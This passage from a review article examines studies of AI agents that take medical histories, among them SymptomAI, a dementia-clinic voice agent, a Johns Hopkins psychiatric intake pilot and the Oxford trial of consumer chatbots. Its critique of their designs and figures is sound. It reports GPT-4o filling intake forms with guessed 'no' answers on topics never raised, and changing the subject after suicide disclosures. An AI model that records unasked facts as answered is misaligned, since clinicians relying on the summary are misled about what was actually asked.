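Neither reason is conclusive. A transcript can seem complete when nothing in it suggests what is missing. If the man with indigestion never mentions the stairs, a doctor may read what seems a full account of reflux and feel no need for more. AMIE was a different system, and it interviewed actors who knew their symptoms.

Another reason for caution is that SymptomAI's advantage came from cases where the clinicians felt neutral or unsure about their own lists. When they were confident, they were about as accurate as SymptomAI. Breda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model copes well with limited information, which may be true. But an unsure doctor would normally ask another question, look at the patient or order a test, so the study's design held the clinicians back most in the cases where they did worst compared with SymptomAI.

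SymptomAI could also have succeeded in those cases by listing the illnesses that most often go with a given complaint. Breda and colleagues consider this possibility but doubt that it explains the results for unusual cases or for people who reported several conditions at once. Knowing which illnesses are common is a legitimate part of diagnosis and would improve a list of five, but it would be less useful for finding the rare patient whose indigestion is caused by a heart problem.

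The clinicians were asked on their form which crucial questions they would have put to the participant. Their answers could show what the transcripts lacked and help a developer improve the interview. Breda and colleagues are releasing the conversations and the clinicians' evaluations to qualified researchers, with identifiers removed, so outsiders may be able to examine what was missing. A direct test of history-taking would still require clinicians to interview some of the participants themselves.

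### Diagnoses reported by the participants

SymptomAI's accuracy could be measured for only a small share of participants. About 40,000 people enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those (8.8%) reported a usable diagnosis. The comparison with clinicians included 517 cases, or 3.7% of the 13,917.

The researchers found only small differences in age, weight and sex between people who reported a diagnosis and the rest. Women made up 77% of those who reported a diagnosis and 68% of all participants. But people whose symptoms cleared up without a visit to a doctor had no diagnosis to report, so the groups must differ in at least one important way. SymptomAI's accuracy is still unknown for minor illnesses that people don't take to a doctor, which are among the complaints they might most like to use an app for.

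A reported diagnosis can also be wrong. The participant may have misunderstood the doctor, the doctor may have been mistaken, or the illness may have developed further since. Such errors lower the measured accuracy of SymptomAI and the clinicians alike, so they do not automatically favour either. Two other features of the study may have favoured SymptomAI:

- Participants saw its list before they reported a diagnosis, and many of them would have seen it before they saw a doctor. Some may have mentioned its suggestions at the visit or later described their diagnosis in its words.
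- Participants who had already seen a doctor could report the diagnosis immediately after the chat. They knew the answer while they were describing their symptoms, and may have emphasised the ones that fitted. This would have made the cases easier for both SymptomAI and the clinicians, and so overstates how well an agent would do with someone who has no idea what is wrong.

To check whether the results applied beyond Fitbit users, the researchers also used a survey of 1,509 people from a commercial panel. SymptomAI's top-5 accuracy, as scored by an automated grader, was 77.7% for this group and 72.6% for the 1,228 app users. However, people on the panel never talked to SymptomAI. They filled in a structured questionnaire about a past illness that a doctor had diagnosed, and the researchers rewrote the answers as a chat. The survey supports the claim that the model can diagnose other people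 from a written history, but it doesn't test the interview.

According to the automated grader, SymptomAI's first diagnosis was correct in 43.2% of the 1,228 cases. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis among its top five ranged from 60.0% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney conditions, which often need a blood test, to 89.6% for mental health conditions. These figures may be slightly too high, since the grader tended to accept matches that the clinicians had rejected.

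The researchers looked at Fitbit data, which do not depend on anyone's report, from 1,546 participants whom SymptomAI had diagnosed with a respiratory infection. They found changes in heart rate and sleep in the days before the chat, which suggests that many of these people were physically ill. This is weaker evidence of SymptomAI's skill, because anyone who read about their cough and fever might have reached the same broad conclusion.

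The researchers also gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, which produced only slightly more accurate lists, possibly because the information in the transcripts, rather than the models' reasoning, had become the main limit. Errors in the reported diagnoses would also lower every model's measured accuracy. The researchers could not rerun the interviews with the newer models, so the comparison could not detect any improvement in their questioning.

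### Preparing patients for a visit

An agent can also lead a conversation without trying to reach a diagnosis. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that helps people prepare to see a doctor. It asks about the visit and the patient's health, explains what is likely to happen, answers general questions, suggests topics to raise and writes a summary.

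The study ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The researchers randomly assigned users to a minimally prompted chatbot or to one of two versions of the preparation agent, which differed in reply length. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The minimally prompted chatbot had to stay on health topics, avoid giving medical advice and keep a summary for the visit, but it had no instructions on how to prepare users for it. The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations, and combines the two versions of the agent because their results were similar.

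One of three primary care clinicians reviewed each of 272 completed sessions and scored every step out of five. A session counted as comprehensive only if every relevant step scored at least four for completeness. Patients answered a survey after 460 of the conversations.

| Share of sessions or survey responses | Preparation agent | Minimally prompted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% |
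| Comprehensive when asking about the patient's situation | 74.6% | 63.9% |
| Suited to the patient's health and goals | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Medically safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% |
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The gain in comprehensive preparation was 16.6 percentage points, or about a third in relative terms. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 29 points, because only 83 sessions with the minimally prompted chatbot were reviewed. The difference in safety was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss of safety. It therefore doesn't establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the agent became more useful without becoming less safe.

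Because the underlying model was the same, the comparison is good evidence that instructions make a difference. It is less clear how much the difference matters, because the clinicians scored the same steps that the preparation agent had been told to carry out. A chatbot without those instructions would leave some of them out, even if it answered the user's question well. The patients' answers are separate evidence, since they did not depend on the clinicians' checklist. But patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so feeling prepared was not a reliable sign of a thorough session.

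The scores are also likely to be too high for a typical user, because clinicians reviewed only conversations in which the patient had covered all the goals chosen at the start, and 42% of the 866 ended before that. The dropout rate was similar for the agent and the chatbot, so it probably did not cause the difference between them. Google has users opt in to each research project in the app separately, and those who do are probably more comfortable with technology than most patients.

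The study had no comparison group that was prepared by a clinician, used a printed list of questions, or received no help. It therefore cannot show that the agent is better than a nurse's phone call or a printed list, only that it is better than a chatbot with few instructions. The study also did not test history-taking, because Tan and colleagues designed the agent to ask just enough to tailor its advice and left the full history to the doctor. They add that an agent meant to pass a history to a clinician might need a longer and more detailed interview.

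It is also unknown whether the preparation improved the visits. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a doctor. Among them, 71.7% of the preparation agent's users and 69.2% of the minimally prompted chatbot's users said they had raised the topics they prepared. Only 13 of the 59 had used the chatbot, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

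## What agents and clinicians each learn in an interview

The clinicians in the SymptomAI study could not question the participants. A few smaller studies either had both an agent and a clinician conduct interviews or scored the history itself instead of the diagnosis. They used models that were old by late 2026, but they come closest to testing whether an agent collects the information a clinician would.

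### A dementia clinic that interviewed patients twice

Doctors who suspect dementia rely heavily on the history, and often on a relative's account, because patients may not remember their symptoms or recognise them as symptoms. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a voice agent on Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, and tested it at a large urban cognitive neurology clinic. The agent covered about 30 topics, including memory, language, personality and movement, with a main question and three or four follow-ups for each. It allowed up to five seconds of silence before speaking, or ten after harder questions, to give patients time to recall.

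The first five participants gave mostly yes-or-no answers, so the researchers rewrote the questions and left those five out of the analysis. The remaining 30 had an average age of 72, and 18 of them came with a spouse, adult child or other companion, who sat beside them in front of a laptop. A specialist interviewed the participants later the same day or up to three months afterwards, without knowing what they had told the agent. The main comparison covers 25 participants with usable recordings of both interviews.

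A neurologist and a second team member labelled 32 symptoms in each transcript as present, absent, ambiguous, resolved in the past, asked about but unanswered, or not discussed. Where the two interviews conflicted, the two raters read both transcripts together and agreed on an answer, which became the reference standard. The agent's transcripts showed 83.5% of the symptoms that were present by that standard (sensitivity; 95% confidence interval 76.3% to 88.7%). They also showed all the absent symptoms as absent, a specificity of 100%.

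Both figures cover only symptoms with a clear yes-or-no answer, so a symptom the agent never raised does not lower its sensitivity. The perfect specificity means nobody reported a symptom to the agent and then denied it to the specialist. But patients denied 371 symptoms to the agent, and for most of these the specialist's interview gave no clear answer to check against. The researchers did not calculate the specialists' sensitivity, so the study cannot show which interviewer was more accurate.

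Agreement on individual symptoms is even less certain. Only 18 symptoms had at least five usable cases. Sensitivity for these ranged from 40% to 100%, and most of the confidence intervals were more than 40 percentage points wide. An agent would save a specialist the most time if the specialist could skip the symptoms it had recorded as absent, but at 83.5% sensitivity, the specialist would skip about one in six of the symptoms that were present.

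### Longer answers, quieter relatives

| | Agent | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the history | 46 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Core symptoms not discussed (median rate) | 13.0% | 30.4% |
| Core symptoms left ambiguous (median rate) | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Average words per patient turn | 32 to 40 | 13 |
| Average words per relative's turn | 37 to 45 | 20 |
| Average number of relative's turns | 17 to 20 | 52 |

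The ranges cover two versions of the agent, one given the whole script at the start and one given one topic at a time. The 21 core symptoms are those that two neurologists thought every new dementia patient should ideally be asked about. The agent covered more of them than the specialists did, but it had nearly twice as long and was instructed to try every topic. Specialists at the clinic have 20 to 30 minutes for the history and choose the questions most likely to affect the diagnosis, so some of their omissions may have been good judgement. Breithaupt and colleagues have not yet tested whether covering the extra symptoms would improve care.

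Patients talked at greater length to the agent than to the specialist, and several praised its patience. Relatives also gave the agent longer answers, but they spoke much less often. Multiplying the average number of turns by their average length gives a rough total of 1,000 words from a relative in the specialist's interview and 600 to 900 in the agent's. The patient's total rises from about 1,100 words to between 1,500 and 2,300. The agent's interview therefore included less from relatives, who were best placed to correct the account of a patient whose memory was in doubt.

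Some relatives went along with the patient's version in front of the agent but contradicted it in front of the specialist. A few told the research team that they had not wanted to upset the patient in an interview that would not affect treatment, but felt they had to speak up with the specialist. This suggests that the low stakes mattered at least as much as talking to a machine, although holding back can also be a sign of low trust. The specialist's interview also always came second, after families had had time to think or ask other relatives. The researchers plan to interview patients and relatives separately by phone. If relatives still withhold information when they are alone and know that the doctor will read the transcript, the agent itself is more likely to be the cause.

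Eleven of the 30 long interviews ended early, seven because the agent mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour. The version that received one topic at a time had higher sensitivity than the other version (87.6% against 78.7%), though the confidence intervals overlap. Its interviews took a median of 62 minutes.

### A clinician disguised as a chatbot

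At a walk-in clinic near Toronto, the agent and the clinician worked under much more similar conditions. In *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 45 waiting patients to a fixed questionnaire, to GPT-4, or to a licensed medical professional who typed as if they were a chatbot. All three had the same 15 questions to cover. All the patients believed they were using a chatbot. They also knew their doctor would see a summary, so they had a reason to answer properly.

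The researchers counted an answer as satisfactory if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant. About 85% of first answers to both GPT-4 and the professionals met this standard, compared with 79.7% for the questionnaire. Follow-up questions raised the figures to 88.2% for GPT-4 and 92.1% for the professionals. Only the difference between the professionals and the questionnaire was statistically significant.

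GPT-4 and the professionals differed more in how they responded to unsatisfactory answers. The professionals followed up on 22 of 41, while GPT-4 followed up on 8 of 37, despite being prompted to pursue vague replies. GPT-4 was reasonably good at asking for more when an answer was only too short, but it moved on after 19 of 20 unclear answers.

One patient told GPT-4 about brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. GPT-4 asked how long both problems had lasted, and the patient replied "2 years", so a doctor could not tell whether the balance problem was old or recent. When another patient reported several unrelated complaints, the professional proposed taking them one by one. The professionals let some poor answers pass, apparently when the missing detail seemed irrelevant to the visit. For example, when a patient with a swollen jaw described the family's illnesses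 as "too many to list", the professional went on to the next question.

The study is small, with 16 patients each for GPT-4 and the professionals, and the researchers had no list of what each patient should have reported. But it is one of the few in which people and a model interviewed real patients through the same text box. It suggests that GPT-4's weakness was in noticing when an answer could mean two things, which a better set of opening questions would not fix.

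### Whether GPT-4o found more or guessed more

Clinicians appear to do worse in a pilot from Johns Hopkins University. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists and psychologists conducted six interviews and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, conducted ten. Software played the patients, following two written cases. The clinicians had 20 minutes of typed chat, and GPT-4o was limited to the average number of messages the clinicians had sent.

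A form then covered ten yes-or-no facts about the patient, such as family psychiatric history, employment, living situation and use of alcohol or drugs. After the clinicians' interviews, 50% of these fields were unclear or unaddressed, compared with 22% after GPT-4o's. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a difference in caution, with clinicians more willing to leave a question open.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The two percentages match the scores from forms that GPT-4o filled in from both sets of transcripts. Those forms had 30 definite answers out of 60 for the clinicians' interviews and 78 out of 100 for GPT-4o's own. If the same model filled in both sets of forms, much of the difference must come from the conversations. GPT-4o's interviews also brought out 22 of 25 facts for which the right answer was yes, compared with seven of 18 for the clinicians. Guessing cannot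 explain this, because every guess in the study was a "no".

GPT-4o also guessed more, with 21 answers from its interviews concerning topics that had never come up, compared with five from the clinicians' interviews. Without these guesses, the share of fields with a definite answer falls to roughly 57% for GPT-4o and 42% for the clinicians, so guessing explains about half of the original gap. Nearly all the guesses were right, because they mostly concerned things that are true of few patients. They would still mislead a doctor, who would read that a patient uses no drugs and assume somebody had asked.

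The ten fields also leave out what the clinicians may have considered most important. Psychiatric intakes at Johns Hopkins often last more than an hour, so a 20-minute limit forced the clinicians to choose what to ask about. After an evasive reply, one clinician spent six consecutive turns on the patient's outlook, hopelessness, suicidal thoughts and possible means of suicide, none of which would have earned a point on the form.

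The researchers scored safety separately, using a language model as the grader. GPT-4o identified the safety concern in nine of ten interviews, and the clinicians identified it in three of six. But GPT-4o obtained useful detail about the concern in only three of those nine interviews, while the clinicians did so in two of their three. In six interviews, GPT-4o changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it. These counts are too small for a reliable comparison, and nobody has yet checked whether the simulated patients disclose suicidal thoughts as real patients do. But changing the subject after a patient hints at suicide is a serious fault, and it would not show up in a count of the facts collected.

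### How much the instructions matter

Developers can try to prevent omissions with a more structured agent. Steinbuch, de Vos-Hillebrand and colleagues built one for *Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History* (2026). It repeatedly checks how relevant and complete each part of the history is, and asks more questions until it has enough detail. They ran it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 3, with simulated patients based on 52 published case reports and 20 scenarios of their own. Three physicians, blinded during scoring, rated how well the system captured the relevant facts, and its accuracy and F1 scores were above 85% on all three models.

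Despite the title, the abstract gives no score for physicians taking the same histories and mentions physicians only as judges, so the 85% cannot show that the system matches a doctor. The abstract also does not define a relevant fact. This matters considerably for published case reports, which are written after the diagnosis is known and tend to omit details that turned out to be irrelevant. A real patient mentions relevant and irrelevant details, and the interviewer has to work out which ones matter.

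An older study, *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* (Huang, Hsieh and Chang, 2024), compared junior doctors with five people without medical training who used ChatGPT to question patient actors. According to a summary in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, ChatGPT-4 gathered information about as well as the junior doctors but was weaker in communication and empathy.

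*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026), a simulation study at Kyoto University, tested how a chatbot's instructions affect its interviews. Six volunteers without medical training played patients from 66 primary care cases. They talked to Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with either a detailed prompt that set out the parts of a medical history or a minimal one that only told it to interview the patient. The model either reasoned internally before each question or did not. The volunteers also used Ubie, a commercial Japanese symptom checker with multiple-choice questions. Three physicians judged how much of each case's checklist the interview had covered.

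| Average share of checklist covered | Detailed prompt with reasoning | Detailed prompt only | Minimal prompt with reasoning | Minimal prompt only | Ubie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 72.3% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 51.1% |
| Presenting complaint | 79.0% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Past illness | 93.0% | 36.0% | 53.5% | 45.6% | 94.7% |
| Family history | 98.2% | 7.1% | 58.9% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
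| Social history | 45.3% | 12.0% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 11.4% |

The detailed prompt and the reasoning each helped overall, and worked best together. But without reasoning, the detailed prompt reduced coverage of the family history from 21.4% to 7.1%. The interview stopped after 15 exchanges, a limit the prompt did not mention, and the model tended to stay on the topics the prompt listed first. If a developer adds good questions to a prompt, the interview may therefore end before the model asks some of the others.

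Coverage also varied by complaint, from 77.6% for palpitations to 46.1% for nausea and vomiting, which can have causes in many parts of the body. Social history scores were low partly because the detailed prompt covered only smoking and alcohol, while the checklist also included occupation and lifestyle. No physician interviewed the volunteers, so it is unclear whether 72.3% is a good score.

These results are compatible with Breda and colleagues' finding that standard and self-chosen questions led to similar diagnostic accuracy. An interview that leaves out the family history can still lead to the right diagnosis, but the doctor then has to collect that history.

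### From the conversation to the summary

A busy doctor may read only the summary, which can omit information obtained in the interview. Summaries written by people have this problem too. A medical resident wrote the summaries in the Toronto study, and Li, Tauseef and colleagues report that the medical professionals who wrote summaries often removed information for brevity and reworded the rest for clarity. Summaries are meant to leave some things out, so a shorter one is not necessarily worse.

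Changes of meaning are harder to defend. In Sorin and Klang's example, a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety". This turns the patient's guess into a finding, and a doctor might then not look for other causes. A summary can also turn a vague memory of when a symptom began into an exact date, or attribute a relative's observation to the patient, which in a dementia clinic could hide a disagreement between the two. Breithaupt and colleagues want future summaries to note such disagreements, quote the patient's own examples, and mark symptoms that nobody discussed or that remained ambiguous. Sorin and Klang add that a summary should record a symptom as denied only if the patient denied it, a rule that would have excluded the guesses in the Johns Hopkins pilot.

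There is little evidence on how often summaries of real intake interviews go wrong. Sorin and Klang describe a pilot in a paediatric emergency department, in which 31 patients or caregivers gave a history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. Physician reviewers noticed missing details about earlier visits but rated the summaries favourably. Such ratings are weak evidence, because a reviewer who reads only the summary may not notice what is missing. In a small spine-clinic study, a chatbot called Spine-GPT produced more complete records on an 18-item assessment, but the study was not randomised and its report gives inconsistent patient numbers.

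Patients can catch some of these errors if they see the summary first. In Sorin and Klang's hypothetical thyroid case, the summary dates the patient's tiredness from a recent change of shifts, and the patient corrects this to several months ago. But a patient who approves a summary may have skimmed it. Sorin and Klang therefore want researchers to record whether the system invited corrections, whether patients made any, and whether the corrections reached the clinician.

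### Counting the concerns that get lost

Sorin and Klang's main proposal starts with asking patients what they hope to discuss, before the interview and without telling the agent. The question should be neutral, such as "What would you like to discuss today?", without examples or suggested priorities. Reviewers then check whether each concern appears in the conversation, the summary and the clinician's later assessment. This lets them distinguish faults in the questioning from faults in the written summary.

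The main result would be the share of patients whose summary omits or misdescribes a main symptom or concern. Suppose 100 patients use an agent. For 20 of them, a main concern never comes up, and for another 10, it comes up but the summary omits or distorts it, so the rate is 30%. A developer who checked the summaries only against the transcripts would find only the 10 cases in which the concern came up. Even if every summary accurately reflected its transcript, the rate would still be 20%.

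Reviewers would explain why each error mattered and record trivial omissions separately. They would also distinguish concerns the clinician deliberately postponed, with a plan to return to them, from those nobody recognised. A comparison group would answer the same opening question and then have the usual intake. Sorin and Klang also suggest giving clinicians a brief form listing the patient's concerns when they would otherwise get the agent's summary.

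Heritage and colleagues used a similar list to count unmet concerns, so the method is workable with human doctors. But a patient who has just told a researcher what they want to discuss may be more likely to mention it to the agent. This would affect both groups, so the comparison would stay fair, but both would probably lose fewer concerns than in ordinary practice. The list may also be incomplete, so Sorin and Klang would separately count useful concerns that the agent brought out but the usual record lacked.

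In clinics where relatives supply part of the history, researchers following the proposal would also need to question the relatives, out of the patient's hearing. In the dementia study, questioning only the patient would not have revealed what the relatives were holding back.

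## The Oxford trial of chatbots used by the public

Many people who describe symptoms to a chatbot use an ordinary consumer product that was not designed to interview patients, with no clinic involved. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. When the chatbots received the full written case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. No doctor interviewed anyone in the trial, so it tests how well people can use a chatbot but doesn't compare chatbots with clinicians.

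### Ten cases and four groups

The researchers drafted ten cases from UK clinical guidelines, and three doctors revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each case described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and past illnesses, with more detail than was needed to choose the level of care, so that participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists served as the reference standard.

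Participants came from an online research panel between August and October 2024 and received £2.25 each. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: GPT-4o, Meta's open model Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants worked through two cases, and each group produced 600 answers.

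For each case, participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one matched a condition on the doctors' list.

### The models alone and with users

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
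| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though according to the paper's abstract they were simply no better. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's were, which fits the "more than 40 percent" in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group also named the more dangerous conditions more often. The groups did not differ significantly in their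 choice of disposition. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

Part of the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, whereas a language model asked for every relevant condition will usually list several. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who also wrote short answers. It also doesn't affect the dispositions, where everyone made a single choice and the gap was much smaller. The models alone averaged 56.3% on dispositions, and Llama 3's score was not statistically significantly higher than that of the people using it. The models' own errors were therefore a large part of the problem in judging urgency, even when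 they were given every fact.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 percentage points below their rate when given the written cases directly. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers.

To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to users. That seems too harsh, since an incomplete first message is normal in any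 medical conversation and a doctor would respond with questions.

Two participants given the brain haemorrhage case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised emergency care. The other left that out, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room.

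Bean and colleagues present this pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the first message mentioned a sudden onset, which is one of the main signs of this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o's more serious failure was reassuring the second participant without asking how the headache began. A stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was unsafe even on the facts GPT-4o had. A chatbot's answers can also vary from one run to the next, so a single pair can't show how much of the difference was due to the wording rather than chance.

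The chatbots also misread information that participants did provide. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot focused its answer on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two others, it started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. One chatbot gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some participants noticed that a chatbot was going wrong and redirected it.

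The largest loss came at the end, when participants had to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbots' suggestions. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. It would be unfair to blame only the users, who had no medical training and had to choose from a list that was mostly wrong. Two participants seem to have relied on how human or confident the chatbot sounded.

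People may also discount a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, reports experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. Most of that evidence concerns stated intentions, though, and few studies have observed whether people follow the advice.

SymptomAI's results suggest that an agent-led interview could recover some of what users leave out, but it wouldn't necessarily help them choose between the suggested conditions. The accuracy of about 75% that Breda and colleagues reported for SymptomAI describes the agent's own list, so it is more comparable to the 69% of Oxford conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition than to the 34.5% figure for users' own answers. Nobody asked SymptomAI's users which condition they believed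 they had after reading the list. This matters less when the list goes to a doctor, as with AMIE in Boston, because the doctor chooses between the conditions.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their ten cases, taken from the widely used MedQA collection. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores for a condition were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching case. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. In *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025), Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, compares the exams to a driving theory test, which does not show that someone can drive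 safely. Marvin Kopka, who led a study of 22 versions of ChatGPT on written cases, is equally sceptical of exam scores in Bionity's *ChatGPT advises going to the doctor too often for harmless complaints*.

The lack of a correlation is somewhat less informative than it looks, because some conditions had very few questions (six for tinnitus, ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage). Their scores are therefore imprecise, which weakens any correlation. The size of the gap is harder to explain by this imprecision.

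Simulated users should be a better test because they hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the participant. They gave it the same case and the same two questions, and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay terms and invent no symptoms. It then chatted with one of the three models before answering. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and case.

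The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right disposition either every time or never, while real people given the same case disagreed with one another.

The researchers fitted a line relating simulated scores to human ones to see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult cases. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one case than on another, people did too. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. With only ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide, up to ±0.51, so a moderate relationship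 could exist for some models. The researchers added these tests after registering their plan for the trial. Even so, a developer relying on the simulation would have expected nearly twice as many users to name a relevant condition as did.

One likely reason is that a model told to forget its medical knowledge still has it. GPT-4o can recognise the important details in a case and mention them early, and it can tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one when it writes its final answer, both of which real participants found difficult.

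### What this means for studies with simulated patients

Several studies of history-taking agents, including the Johns Hopkins pilot by Shi and colleagues and the test of a structured agent by Steinbuch and colleagues, used simulated patients. These studies remain useful despite the Oxford result, because the agent asked the questions and the simulated patient only had to answer them, without judging any advice. But a simulated patient that gives unusually clear and complete answers will still make an interviewer look better than it is, so a score such as the 85% reported by Steinbuch and colleagues should not be used to predict performance with real patients.

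Comparisons between two agents may be more reliable, because both face the same simulated patients. Tao and colleagues found a very large difference between two versions of PreA this way, and unrealistic patients are unlikely to explain all of it. The Oxford trial examined whether simulations predict which cases people find hard, but it tested too few models (three) to establish whether simulations rank models correctly.

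The error in simulated scores also varies, so researchers cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. The simulations underestimated the agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English. Medical conversations may differ from retail ones, but a bias that varies with the speaker would be a serious problem in a tool for the general public.

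One possible improvement is to make the simulated patient less articulate. *VeriSim* (2026) adds the kinds of noise found in patients' communication, and scores fell from 78.4 to 62.8 for one large medical model and from 64.2 to 41.8 for a small one. Human evaluators rated the simulated conversations highly, but a conversation can look realistic without predicting where real people will fail. Only a comparison with real users can test whether it does.

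*SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulation more modestly, to find and fix unsafe behaviour in chatbots. Its developers based their simulated users on real conversations with chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. They acknowledge that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that the chatbots still need live monitoring after release. Finding faults seems a sensible use of simulated users, because a fault is worth fixing whether or not the simulation predicts how often it would occur.

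Written cases can also be easier to diagnose than laypeople's own accounts. Breda and colleagues tested Gemini on 50 short cases written for evaluating symptom checkers, and its first five diagnoses included the correct one in 91.5% of them. For their app users' conversations, the figure was 72.6%, even though the conversations were almost ten times as long on average. The illnesses differed between the two sets, so not all of the drop comes from how people describe symptoms, but Breda and colleagues also attribute it to the ambiguity of what laypeople report.

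### Participants who were not ill

According to The Star, Ethan Goh, who leads a group evaluating medical AI at Stanford, objected that people may talk differently about made-up cases than about their own health. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they accept that the trial left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Unlike a sick person, the participants had the relevant facts written out in plain English. In that respect they resembled the patient actors in the AMIE studies, except that they had no training and nobody led the interview. But a person in pain can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to persist than someone paid £2.25. Because the control group worked under the same conditions, the comparison between groups is more reliable than the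 percentages themselves. It could still be biased against chatbots if extra effort helps more in a long conversation than in a quick search.

### Models that have since been replaced

All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4o that the researchers tested. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that newer models are significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The second improvement is more relevant because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full case, and more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. More questions could bring out facts like the sudden start of a headache. But the sixfold figure comes from the company's own data, and newer models may still ask follow-up questions infrequently if the original rate was low.

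Newer models had much more room to improve on dispositions. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Better models could even widen the gap between how well a chatbot performs alone and how well people do with its help.

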